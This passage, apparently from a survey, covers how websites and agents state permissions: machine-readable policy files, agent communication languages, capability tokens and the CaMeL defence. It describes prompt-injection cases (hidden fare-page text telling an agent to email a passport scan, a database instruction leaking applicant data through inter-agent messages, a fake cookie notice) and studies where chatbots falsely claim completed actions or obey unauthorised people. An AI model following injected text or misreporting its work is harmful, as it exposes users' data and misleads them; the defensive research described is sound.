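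*Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026) covers constraints on measurable quantities and proves that if its method finds a conflict between two policies, no request can satisfy both. If the ticket site sold to agents only at 90 euros or more, software could tell the traveller straight away that an agent with an 80-euro limit could never buy a ticket there.

Such comparisons avoid one of the difficulties above because they need no record of past events, but they still depend on both sides using the same terms and meaning what they write. The official semantics are also unfinished. In the W3C draft, the section on what an evaluator should report contains only a note that it is still to be written, and Salas and colleagues say that another team's evaluator, which is based on the draft, is incomplete for that reason. *A Future Path for ODRL* (Iannella, 2026) proposes a new working group to run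 from January 2027 to December 2028, with a semantic model and policy evaluation among its tasks.

### TDMRep and RSL

Most website owners will never write a policy like the one above. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024) is much simpler. It lets owners reserve their rights over text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of content, in the way European copyright law expects. Setting the `tdm-reservation` field to 1 reserves the rights, and the `tdm-policy` field gives the address of a policy, which can be in ODRL, for anyone who wants a licence.

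A crawler that can't read ODRL can still read the reservation value of 1, but the reservation covers every kind of mining. Slides that W3C (2025) published from a November meeting acknowledge that people see this as all or nothing. They suggest keeping both fields and adding detail to the ODRL policy, for example by permitting mining for any purpose except AIPREF's `train-ai`. The most important distinction would then be in the ODRL policy, which fewer crawlers can read.

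Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, focuses on payment. A `License` line in robots.txt points to a separate file, where the site's owner lists permitted and prohibited uses, such as search and AI training, and what each permitted use costs. The owner can ask for a fee each time a crawler fetches a page, a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer, or just a credit. RSL has a fixed list of uses and payment types, so owners don't need to invent terms as the ticket site did. A server can count fetches and charge for them, but the owner has to rely on the AI company's count to charge per answer.

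### A permission file for clicks and forms

Marro and colleagues propose agent-permissions.json, a file in which a site owner can state, for example, that agents may use a search form but not the "Pay" button. Licences for content don't help with rules of this kind. The file sits at a fixed location on the site, and a page can link to its own version, which then replaces the general one.

Each *resource rule* in the file has a verb, a selector, a value that allows or forbids the action, and optional modifiers. The verb names the action, such as `read_content`, `click_element`, `follow_link` or `submit_form`. The selector picks out part of the page, using the same patterns as web style sheets (CSS). For example, `#pay` means the element with the identifier "pay", `.no-agent` means every element with that label, and `*` means every element. Modifiers can limit how often an agent acts, how many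 actions it runs at once and what time of day it acts, or require a person's confirmation.

```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#fare-search",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10,
                                   "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
  { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
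],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Hold seats the customer has not asked for." }
]
```

Under these rules, an agent may search for fares ten times an hour and may press the payment button after a person has confirmed. The file can also list programming interfaces that the owner prefers agents to use, since those are more reliable than clicking through pages meant for people.

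Marro and colleagues' library applies the resource rules in the browser driver, the software that carries out an agent's clicks, so a forbidden click never reaches the page, even if hidden text there has led the model to attempt it. For site owners, this is better than a written request, at least where operators use the library.

However, the rules are literal. If a designer renames the payment button from `pay` to `pay-now`, the rule no longer matches anything. A ban on clicking a button might also fail to cover an agent that submits the same form another way, so a careful owner would write a rule for each verb. Rate limits also don't cap total traffic, because each agent's software counts only its own requests. A thousand agents that all obey the limit could still submit 10,000 searches an hour.

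*Action guidelines* cover behaviour that no single element represents. Marro and colleagues give the examples of telling agents not to send direct messages to users, except the site's administrators, and asking them to add "_bot" to any username they register. The library puts these guidelines into the model's prompt. The model will often follow them, but nothing blocks an action that breaks them.

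Because of the risk of prompt injection, Marro and colleagues tell developers to treat the file as untrusted input, keep its rules separate from the user's task, and restrict which parts can affect critical actions. This advice is sound, but it weakens the guidelines, because a model that is more suspicious of text from websites will follow an honest site owner's requests less reliably. A guideline may also work against the user without any trickery. For example, "Agents must not compare our fares with other sites" is a clear instruction that the traveller would want the agent to ignore.

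### ai.txt, agents.txt and terms.txt

Several other proposals use a text file in the style of robots.txt. The ai.txt proposal lets owners attach AI actions, such as training or summarising, to paths and parts of pages. At least two designs are called agents.txt, one in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) and one in *AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026). In *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), owners set a decision for each purpose on each path.

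| File | What rules attach to | What owners can add | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-permissions.json | Page elements, general behaviour | Rate limits, human confirmation, plain-English guidelines | Clicks and forms, in the agent's browser driver |
| ai.txt | Paths, page elements | AI actions | Nothing before access |
| agents.txt (Bandara and colleagues) | Types of agent | Token limits, login and licence requirements | Subscriptions, limits on known accounts |
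| agents.txt (Cardillo) | Services the site offers to agents | Protocols, login methods, rate limits | Whatever the server enforces separately |
| terms.txt | Paths and purposes | Prices, limits on use | Operator's signature, delegation, payment |

According to Marro and colleagues, ai.txt can't forbid clicks, set rate limits or require human approval. It is therefore closer to AIPREF than to a file that governs agents' actions.

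Cardillo's file mostly lists what agents can do. The ticket site could list a fare search, its address, the protocol to use and a limit of 60 requests a minute. If the file has no separate path rules, agents may use only the addresses it lists, which reverses the default in robots.txt. An owner can also give a named agent a higher limit, but the name comes from the User-Agent header, which is easy to fake. Cardillo acknowledges that the file is advisory and that servers must enforce every restriction themselves. The draft expires on 14 December 2026 and cites an earlier agents.txt draft that has already expired.

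Bandara and colleagues make the much stronger claim that their version is "not an honor system". In their design, an agent uses extra HTTP headers to state its identity, whom it represents and what it intends to do. The owner's file has a section for each type of visitor. If the agent declares `Agent-Intent: training`, the server automatically applies the section for training crawlers, which in their example requires a licence.

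But a training crawler could declare `personal-use` instead. In the same example, personal agents need no login and may read 100,000 tokens of text a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Even a server that followed the file correctly would then apply the wrong section. Bandara and colleagues want a cryptographic signature to accompany the identity header, which would make impersonation harder. The signature would show which operator sent the request, but not what the operator planned to do with the page. The example file also has a section that refuses access to `malicious-bot`, but malicious bots are unlikely to identify themselves that way.

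Parts of the design do not rely on trust. A subscriber can give an agent a token that carries the subscription, and the server can verify the token before opening a paid article. The server can also count how much text each account has read. But it still has to trust the agent about purpose, the distinction publishers care about most.

Chowdhury deals with this problem more openly in terms.txt, where an owner might allow search, charge $0.002 per training request, and refuse training on premium pages. The agent signs its declared purpose along with the request. The server checks the signature, any delegation from a user and any payment, then returns the page with a signed receipt. The scheme needs no outside company between the site and its visitors. In Chowdhury's test implementation of about 600 lines of code, the checks added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds per request.

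As Chowdhury points out, a signature on a declared purpose proves who made the declaration, but not that it is true. The receipts provide evidence, so if an operator declares a search purpose and then never sends a visitor to the site, the owner can show what the operator declared and withdraw its access. What a model later does with a page it lawfully received is still a matter for contracts.

However, the prices give companies a reason not to sign their requests. Chowdhury's sample file allows unsigned requests for ordinary article pages so that existing software keeps working. A company that signs and admits to training would pay 2,000 dollars for a million articles that it could get for free without signing. Owners can prevent this by requiring a signature on every page, as the sample does for premium pages, but they would then block all software that doesn't sign, including ordinary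 browsers.

The two agents.txt designs also can't coexist on one site, because both put the file at the same address in incompatible formats. An agent built for one design could find a file written for the other.

### Rules for programs and rules for models

The ticket site's owner can write rules for a program to check or for a model to interpret. A program applies the `#pay` rule the same way every time, however persuasive the page's text is. But the owner's main concern may be that agents hold seats nobody means to buy, and no element on the page corresponds to that. A model can understand the sentence in the guidelines and may apply it sensibly in a case the owner never considered. However, two models may apply it differently, and the owner can't test every model.

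A site owner can also write instructions in plain language and have them turned into rules before any agent arrives. Marro and colleagues built a tool that takes instructions such as "don't let agents click links with 'buy' in the text", searches the site for matching elements and writes the resource rules. The owner can then check and correct the rules before agents use the site, and run the tool again after a redesign. This works for instructions that can be translated into rules about particular buttons and forms.

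For the rest, the owner has to use a countable limit that approximates the intended rule. For example, the site's server could cap each customer at four unpaid reservations, and no agent could get around the cap by arguing. But the cap would also block a teacher booking seats for a class, and it would still let someone who never intended to travel hold four reservations.

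## How did the first agent communication languages handle norms?

A permission file carries rules in one direction, from a site's owner to any agent that visits. Agents that trade or share work also have to make requests and promises to each other, and researchers designed languages for this in the 1990s. An agent could use these languages to ask for something or agree to do it, but they had no message for granting or refusing permission.

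### Messages as speech acts

Philosophers call an utterance that does something, such as promising or ordering, a *speech act*. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which came out of a US defence research programme, applied the idea to software. Each message begins with a word that names the act. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) uses the example of `ask-one`, which an agent sends to a server to get the price of IBM shares. The content can be in any language, and the software that carries the messages ignores it except to find where it begins and ends.

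The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, developed a rival language called FIPA-ACL. FIPA (2002) defines 22 acts in its standard, including `inform`, `request`, `agree` and `refuse`. If the traveller's agent used the language to hand over the search for fares, the message might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name first-agent)
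  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name second-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name second-agent)
      (find-fares paris lyon)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :reply-with search1)
```

The second agent could reply with `agree`, and later with an `inform` that contains the cheapest fare. FIPA defines each act by what the sender must believe or intend before sending it. These are the conditions for `inform`, where *i* is the sender, *j* the receiver and φ the statement:

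```
Before sending:   B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
Intended effect:  B_j φ
```

The first line means that the sender believes φ and does not believe that the receiver already has a view on whether φ is true. The second line means that the receiver comes to believe φ, although the receiver is free to doubt it. For a `request`, the sender must not already believe that the receiver intends to perform the requested action.

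FIPA defines `agree` as a special kind of `inform`, in which the sender reports that it intends to perform the action. If an agent agrees to run a search and drops the intention a minute later, its message was still correct. Likewise, `cancel` only tells the receiver that the sender no longer wants the action done, and FIPA adds that the receiver may ignore even an explicit request to stop.

None of FIPA's 22 communicative acts permits or forbids anything. An agent can `refuse` a request because the other agent has "insufficient privilege", but no act grants that privilege. The closest act to a norm is `request-when`, which asks an agent to do something once some condition holds. Its description includes a commitment that persists until the agent acts, the requester cancels, or the agent gives notice that it can't comply. However, the act's formal definition leaves out this commitment and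 includes only a report of what the requester intends.

### The objection that nobody can check a belief

If the second agent informs the first that the cheapest fare is 95 euros when the site lists one at 72, it has broken FIPA's rules only if it believed something else. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, had been raising this problem since 1998. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) argues that defining messages' meanings by beliefs and intentions doesn't suit agents that different people build for different purposes, because there is no uniform way to determine what such agents believe.

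Most programs have no component labelled "beliefs". Even if two programs store the same sentence under that label, the rest of their code may use it differently. An outsider therefore has to rely on the designer's description to judge whether an agent follows the language. In 2002, FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the formal model. KQML had the same problem, because Labrou and Finin's *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* also defined its messages by agents' "cognitive" states.

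The conditions can also forbid useful messages. A buyer who repeats "so the fare is 72 euros" at the end of a negotiation breaks the rule against telling the receiver what it already knows, though the repetition would be useful in a later dispute. FIPA also assumes that agents are sincere, and a footnote excludes cases where an agent might not want to be sincere from the standard's scope. These assumptions were more reasonable in the France Télécom system that FIPA took its model from, where a cooperative program served a single user.

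### Commitments that outsiders can check

Singh's alternative defines messages by the obligations they create in public. A *social commitment*, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), means that the debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. When the ticket site offers a seat, it might create this one:

C(ticket site, traveller, 72 euros paid by 18:00, ticket sent within ten minutes of payment)

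| Time | Message | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The site offers the seat on these terms | Created, but the site owes nothing yet |
| 14:20 | The first agent pays 72 euros | Condition met, so the site owes a ticket by 14:30 |
| 14:24 | The site sends the ticket | Discharged |

If no ticket has arrived by 14:30, the site has violated the commitment. If nobody pays by 18:00, the commitment lapses and nobody is at fault. The traveller can also release the site by turning the offer down. Anyone with a copy of the messages can work out which of these happened. The commitment binds the site whether or not it meant to deliver, just as an auction bid binds a bidder who didn't mean it.

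The parties still need to agree on which messages create which commitments, and they need a reliable, timestamped record. Commitments also work much better for deliveries and payments than for usage limits, because a company that broke a promise not to train on the fares pages would send no message revealing it.

### Institutions with a gatekeeper for every agent

Agents can break their commitments. A group at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, including Marc Esteva and Carles Sierra, wanted more control and developed *electronic institutions*, which fix what agents are permitted and forbidden to do and under what circumstances (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005, *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*). Designers divide an activity such as a market into scenes, each with its own roles and a set order of messages.

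Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe the software that runs such an institution. Agents never contact each other directly. Each has a *governor*, a program that handles all its communication, and a message goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the message to its governor.
2. The governor forwards it to the scene manager, which knows the rules and what has happened so far.
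3. If the message is valid at that point, the scene manager passes it to the recipients' governors, and they deliver it.
4. If it isn't valid, nobody else receives it, and the governor tells the sender that the action failed.

In a demonstration auction run on AMELI, the scene manager rejected a bid from a buyer called BIGWire for zero units at 18 euros. Each agent has a governor that keeps a list of the agent's obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, the governor adds an obligation to pay, and it removes the entry once the buyer has paid. Agents and governors exchange FIPA-ACL messages, but the institution's rules depend on who sent which message in which scene, so AMELI can apply them without access to the agents' beliefs.

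### Regimentation and enforcement

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, distinguish two ways to make norms effective. *Regimentation* makes a violation impossible, as when AMELI withholds an invalid bid. *Enforcement* leaves the violation possible but detects it and responds, usually with a penalty. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat choosing between them as part of designing any normative multi-agent system.

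Regimentation prevents harm, but only if every relevant action passes through the gatekeeper. Someone has to run that gatekeeper, and everyone else has to trust it. AMELI needs a governor for each agent and a manager for each scene, which critics considered resource-intensive. The designer must also express the rule as a test that software can apply immediately, so legitimate exceptions get blocked too. A gatekeeper that filters messages can't make an agent send one. AMELI can stop a buyer from bidding zero, but it only keeps an unpaid debt on the list, and Esteva and colleagues describe no penalty for a buyer who never pays.

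Enforcement can cover a debt like this, but the seller bears the loss in the meantime. It also requires monitoring, a way to identify the violator, and a penalty that matters to whoever runs the agent. Its advantage is that it can show that a rule is wrong. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that penalises some disobedient agents but also logs their disobedience as a sign that the rule may need reform. The system excludes trolls from that process. Full regimentation would leave such a system with little disobedience to learn from.

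Regimentation through the payment card is clearly better for the traveller's 80-euro limit, because an agent has no good reason to exceed it without asking. A rule against holding seats that nobody means to buy is better suited to enforcement, because the site may not detect a violation until the reservation expires.

### Why the open web did without them

Both languages were used mainly inside individual projects, and in the late 1990s agents from different vendors still couldn't talk to each other. Many researchers blamed KQML's lack of formal definitions, which had let each group develop its own dialect. FIPA's formulas were supposed to fix this, but by Singh's argument they couldn't, because nobody could test whether an agent complied with them.

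A more practical explanation, from Singh (2018) in *Service-Oriented Computing*, is that a fixed list of message types rarely fits a particular application, so developers add their own meanings and leave them undocumented. Singh recommends specifying new messages for each application and using commitments to define their meaning.

Other researchers thought that semantics mattered no more than practical questions such as integration with the web and the supporting services agents would need. Electronic institutions are some evidence for this view. They avoided Singh's objection because software could check their rules, but they did not spread across the web either. They required everyone to join a system that somebody else ran, while a website could publish a form or a programming interface. Institutions made more sense where one company controlled the whole system, and by 2006 a hotel information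 system built on similar ideas was running in ten hotels.

### Promises made by language models

Language models remove one old obstacle because they can interpret messages whose types nobody has standardised. Developers have again produced competing protocols, including MCP and A2A. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) compares nine and finds that none is universally accepted. Two studies from October 2026 used Singh's earlier concept of commitments to test how models handle promises.

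In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots make promises they can't keep. For example, a chatbot that runs only when its user writes may still say "I'll remind you tomorrow". They gave models 293 requests that invite such promises. Without any tools, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of replies, mostly by promising something they couldn't do and sometimes by claiming to have done it already. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, though it also served as the judge. The automatic checker raised some false alarms, but the open models' failure rate is still at least 31.5% after discounting them.

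With a scheduling tool, the open models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the system can do | −20.9 points | No real change | +1.9 points |
| Instruct the model to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
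| Check replies and rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best, but it only makes the reply honest, and the user still has no reminder. The check also depends on knowing which tools the agent has. An operator knows this, but the ticket site does not, so the site can see whether an agent kept a promise but can't tell beforehand whether the agent could keep it.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines how promises end. In commitment theory, the creditor can release the debtor, as can anyone whom the creditor or the operator's policy authorises. In the paper's scripted office chats, an assistant promises, for example, to book a room for Alice once an agenda is final. Somebody then cancels, and the agenda later becomes final.

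The six models made two opposite mistakes, keeping a promise after Alice had cancelled it and dropping one when a colleague with no authority said to. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, booked the room in 69% of runs after Alice had cancelled. It usually acknowledged her message and then lost track of it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when the colleague said to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. Forgetting explains part of this, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs.

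A paragraph stating who may cancel largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but did not fix the smaller models' mistake. A constant reminder that the promise was owed to Alice made three models more likely to act after she had cancelled, because the reminder still listed the commitment as open.

Wei and colleagues also had five of the models keep a ledger of their promises and every change to them. Four of the five then almost never carried out a cancelled promise. But without the policy, the models recorded cancellations by people with no authority in 42% to 85% of runs. With both the ledger and the policy, another OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four improved by 4 to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

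The colleagues in these chats were mistaken or presumptuous, but none was trying to deceive the assistant. An agent buying train tickets would also deal with strangers who could gain by falsely claiming that the traveller has changed her mind, and the ledger has not been tested against that kind of deception.

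## How does a capability differ from a published rule?

Permission files, rights policies and promises between agents describe what software should do, but something else has to stop an agent that ignores them. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. An agent without a capability for the ticket site's checkout can't pay there, whether or not it has read any rule about paying.

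### Lists of users and tokens for holders

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that run several people's programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the computation could, for example, read it or write to it.

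Most systems instead use an *access control list*, which is attached to the resource and names its permitted users. In principle, capabilities and access control lists record the same information. In this table for the ticket site, each column is an access control list, and each row shows the capabilities one agent holds.

| | Fare search | Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes |
| Second agent | Yes | No |

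Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that the two methods stop being equivalent once anything changes. If the first agent starts a second agent, the site can't add the second agent to its list until it learns that the agent exists and what to call it. With capabilities, the first agent can pass one of its own to the second. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

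Another difference is that users on an access control list refer to a resource by its name, which anyone can write down. This caused a well-known accident in the 1970s.

### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes what happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Tymshare kept its compiler, which translates users' code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler could write to any file there, because it had to record usage statistics.
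2. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output.
3. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in SYSX too.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy argues that checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and that a ban on naming files in SYSX would stop people who had legitimate access. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two kinds of authority, but some programs needed more than two.

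In a capability system, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and uses each for its intended purpose. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, so the trick fails without any check on file names.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, connects this story to AI agents. Suppose the traveller's agent can read web pages and send email from the traveller's account, and a fares page contains hidden instructions to email the traveller's passport scan to a stranger. If the agent follows them, the mail server receives a valid request from an agent with permission to send email, so it sends the scan. As at Tymshare, one party chose how to use authority that another had supplied.

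Hardy's solution, though, depends on the program using each capability for the right purpose. A compiler's code can do that reliably, but injected text can cause a language model to pick the wrong one. Capabilities therefore protect the traveller mainly by limiting what the agent can do. The passport scan would be safe if the agent couldn't send email, or could send it only to the traveller. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers that takes a similar approach, deliberately building agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks.

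### Can people confine and revoke capabilities?

Miller and colleagues defend *object capabilities*, which are references from one piece of software to another. In most such systems, the operating system or programming language keeps these references separate from ordinary data. They compare them with access control lists on seven properties:

| Property | Meaning | Access control lists | Object capabilities |
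|---|---|---|---|
| No designation without authority | Anyone who can refer to a resource can also use it | No | Yes |
| Dynamic subject creation | Programs can start new programs that have their own rights | Not in practice | Yes |
| Subject-aggregated authority management | Holders manage their own rights, instead of someone editing a list for each resource | Not in practice | Yes |
| No ambient authority | A program must choose which right it is using | No | Yes |
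| Composability of authorities | A resource can itself hold and use capabilities | Unspecified | Yes |
| Access-controlled delegation channels | A program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach | Unspecified | Yes |
| Dynamic resource creation | New resources can appear at any time | Yes | Yes |

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be confined, because a program can't send anything to another program without a capability to reach it. If no chain of capabilities connects the first agent to a data broker, the agent can't give the broker access. They were answering critics who said confinement was impossible because anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. Most capability systems also have separate controls for writing data and writing capabilities. An influential 1984 argument for the critics' view relied on the assumption that a program able to do one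 could do the other.

An agent can cut off access it has shared, although critics also said that nobody could revoke a capability. Miller and colleagues agree that the holder keeps the capability itself, but show how to make it useless. The first agent gives the second agent access to a *forwarder*, a small program that passes requests to the fare search, instead of direct access to the search. When the first agent switches the forwarder off, the second agent can no longer search, and neither can anyone it shared the access with.

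However, Miller and colleagues accept that both criticisms apply to capabilities that work like keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. Web tokens are strings of characters, so they are much closer to keys. The second agent could post its token on a public forum, and the ticket site couldn't prevent it. Limiting what each token allows is therefore very important.

### Tokens that anyone can restrict

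*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it. The token, called a macaroon, uses HMAC, a function that computes a short signature from a secret key and a message. Only someone with the key can compute the signature, and the key can't be worked out from the signature.

The first signature is computed from the service's secret key *K* and an identifier. Each new restriction gets a signature that uses the previous signature as its key. In the train ticket example, the chain could look like this:

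```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token-4821")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "price <= 80 EUR")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = search")
```

1. The ticket site gives the traveller's software the identifier and `s0`.
2. The traveller's software adds the price limit and computes `s1`. It gives the first agent the identifier, the limit and `s1`, but not `s0`.
3. The first agent adds the restriction to searching and computes `s2`. It gives the second agent the identifier, both restrictions and `s2`, but not `s1`.
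4. The second agent sends everything it received with each request. The site recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with `s2`, and checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

The price limit has no effect on a search, but it would matter if the first agent used its own token to pay. The second agent might try to get around the restriction to searching:

| What the second agent tries | What happens |
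|---|---|
| Pays with the token as it is | The signature is valid, but the site refuses because the token only allows searching |
| Deletes "action = search" and sends `s2` | The site computes `s1`, which doesn't match `s2`, and refuses |
| Adds "action = pay" and computes a new signature from `s2` | The signature is valid, but no request can be both a search and a payment, so the token is now useless |

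To remove the restriction, the second agent would need `s1`, which it could get from `s2` only by reversing HMAC. López-Alt (2013) studied the design formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues report that she completed security proofs for three versions of it.

If the site checks each request against the price limit separately, the first agent could buy two tickets for 60 euros each. A limit on overall spending would work only if the site kept a running total.

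A restriction can also require proof from another service, such as an app on the traveller's phone that confirms payments. The restriction contains a new key, encrypted once for the app and once for the ticket site. After the traveller confirms, the app uses that key to sign a second macaroon, which it can set to expire within seconds. The agent sends both macaroons to the site. The site can then check which app confirmed the payment and how recently, which it couldn't do with the value *true* in a permission file. It still can't check whether the traveller read the price before confirming.

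Only the ticket site can verify its macaroons, because verification requires *K*, and anyone with *K* could also create tokens without restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues outline a version based on public keys, which lets other services check a token without being able to issue one. Biscuit and UCAN, two newer token formats, also use public-key signatures. In 2014, public-key methods were much slower than HMACs. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues tested, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while generating a key pair for RSA, a common public-key method, took 54,000.

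Macaroons can work with OAuth, the system most web services use to issue access tokens. However, slides by Madden (2024) list the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them.

### CaMeL and untrusted text

A restricted token doesn't help when injected text makes an agent misuse a right it needs, for example by buying the wrong ticket for less than 80 euros. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which tries to keep untrusted text from influencing what an agent does. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design:

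1. A *planning model* sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. A *quarantined model* reads web pages and emails and extracts information from them, but it can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against security policies.

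Debenedetti and colleagues call the tags "capabilities", though they describe data and don't give anyone a right to use something. For the traveller, the planning model might write this:

```
page = search_fares("Paris", "Lyon")
fare = quarantined_model("Find the cheapest fare", page)
if fare.price <= 80:
    buy_ticket(fare.id)
```

Hidden text on the fares page can't make the agent email a passport scan, because the program has no step that sends email. But the text could make the quarantined model select a 200-euro ticket and report its price as 72 euros. The tags show that the fare came from a web page, but a policy that blocked payments for that reason would block every purchase, because every fare comes from a web page. The interpreter could ask the traveller to approve the payment instead, but Willison warns that people who get too many such requests start approving everything. A macaroon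 with an 80-euro limit would stop this purchase, because the ticket site would check the limit against the real price.

### How well CaMeL works

Willison quotes Debenedetti and colleagues as saying that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material such as emails and web pages. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it again with newer models, on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setup:

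| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL makes a large difference for two of the older models. The benchmark can show little benefit for the newer ones, since none of its attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have succeeded against every frontier model tested. The main reason to use CaMeL with the newer models is to protect against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

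The drop in completed tasks is easier to measure. On AssetOpsBench, another set of tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Those tests applied no security policies to the data passed to tools. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching these policies on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking section. An operator who wants all of CaMeL's protection should therefore expect a larger drop than the AssetOpsBench figures.

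All the attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests exploited messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, they asked a team of three agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both treated this text as data. But the coordinator pasted its summary into a message to the third agent, which took the whole message as instructions from its user and sent both the Slack message and the email.

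Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, separates instructions from data in every message between agents. The interpreter doesn't allow anything from a tool into the instructions. No attacks succeeded against this version, and it completed only slightly fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL. However, both agents have to follow the scheme. If another company runs the second agent in the train ticket example, the first agent can't easily check that it does.

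CaMeL also works less well when the planning model can't predict what the agent will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for agents that look at a screen and click. The planning model had to prepare for many situations, so its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of frontier models' usual performance.

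Attackers could also influence which part of a program ran. For example, a program might include a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and clicking it took the agent to the attacker's site. The attacker had made an existing step do something harmful without adding a new step to the program.

CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "close every support ticket you open". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to strengthen these checks by examining the entire program before it runs. If the program could break a rule, the software shows the planning model how, and the model tries to repair the program. The check can also catch a program that might pay before the customer confirms. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe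 programs.

Garby and colleagues found that secrets can leak through steps that a program skips. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and a program changes it to "no" only if the customer's bank balance is low. The program then sends an email if the variable is still "yes". When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high. Injected text can't add this code to the program, so the practical risk may be small, but no proof rules out such leaks in CaMeL. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs about how information can flow. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policies, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

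### Purpose, excess permission and revocation

A capability controls an action, but not the reason for it or what happens to the data afterwards. A restriction such as "purpose = search" would depend on the agent stating its purpose truthfully, as the declared purposes in agents.txt and terms.txt do. CaMeL's tags can track data only while its interpreter is handling it. So even if the site requires a token for every page, the ban on training is still a signal that the agent can ignore.

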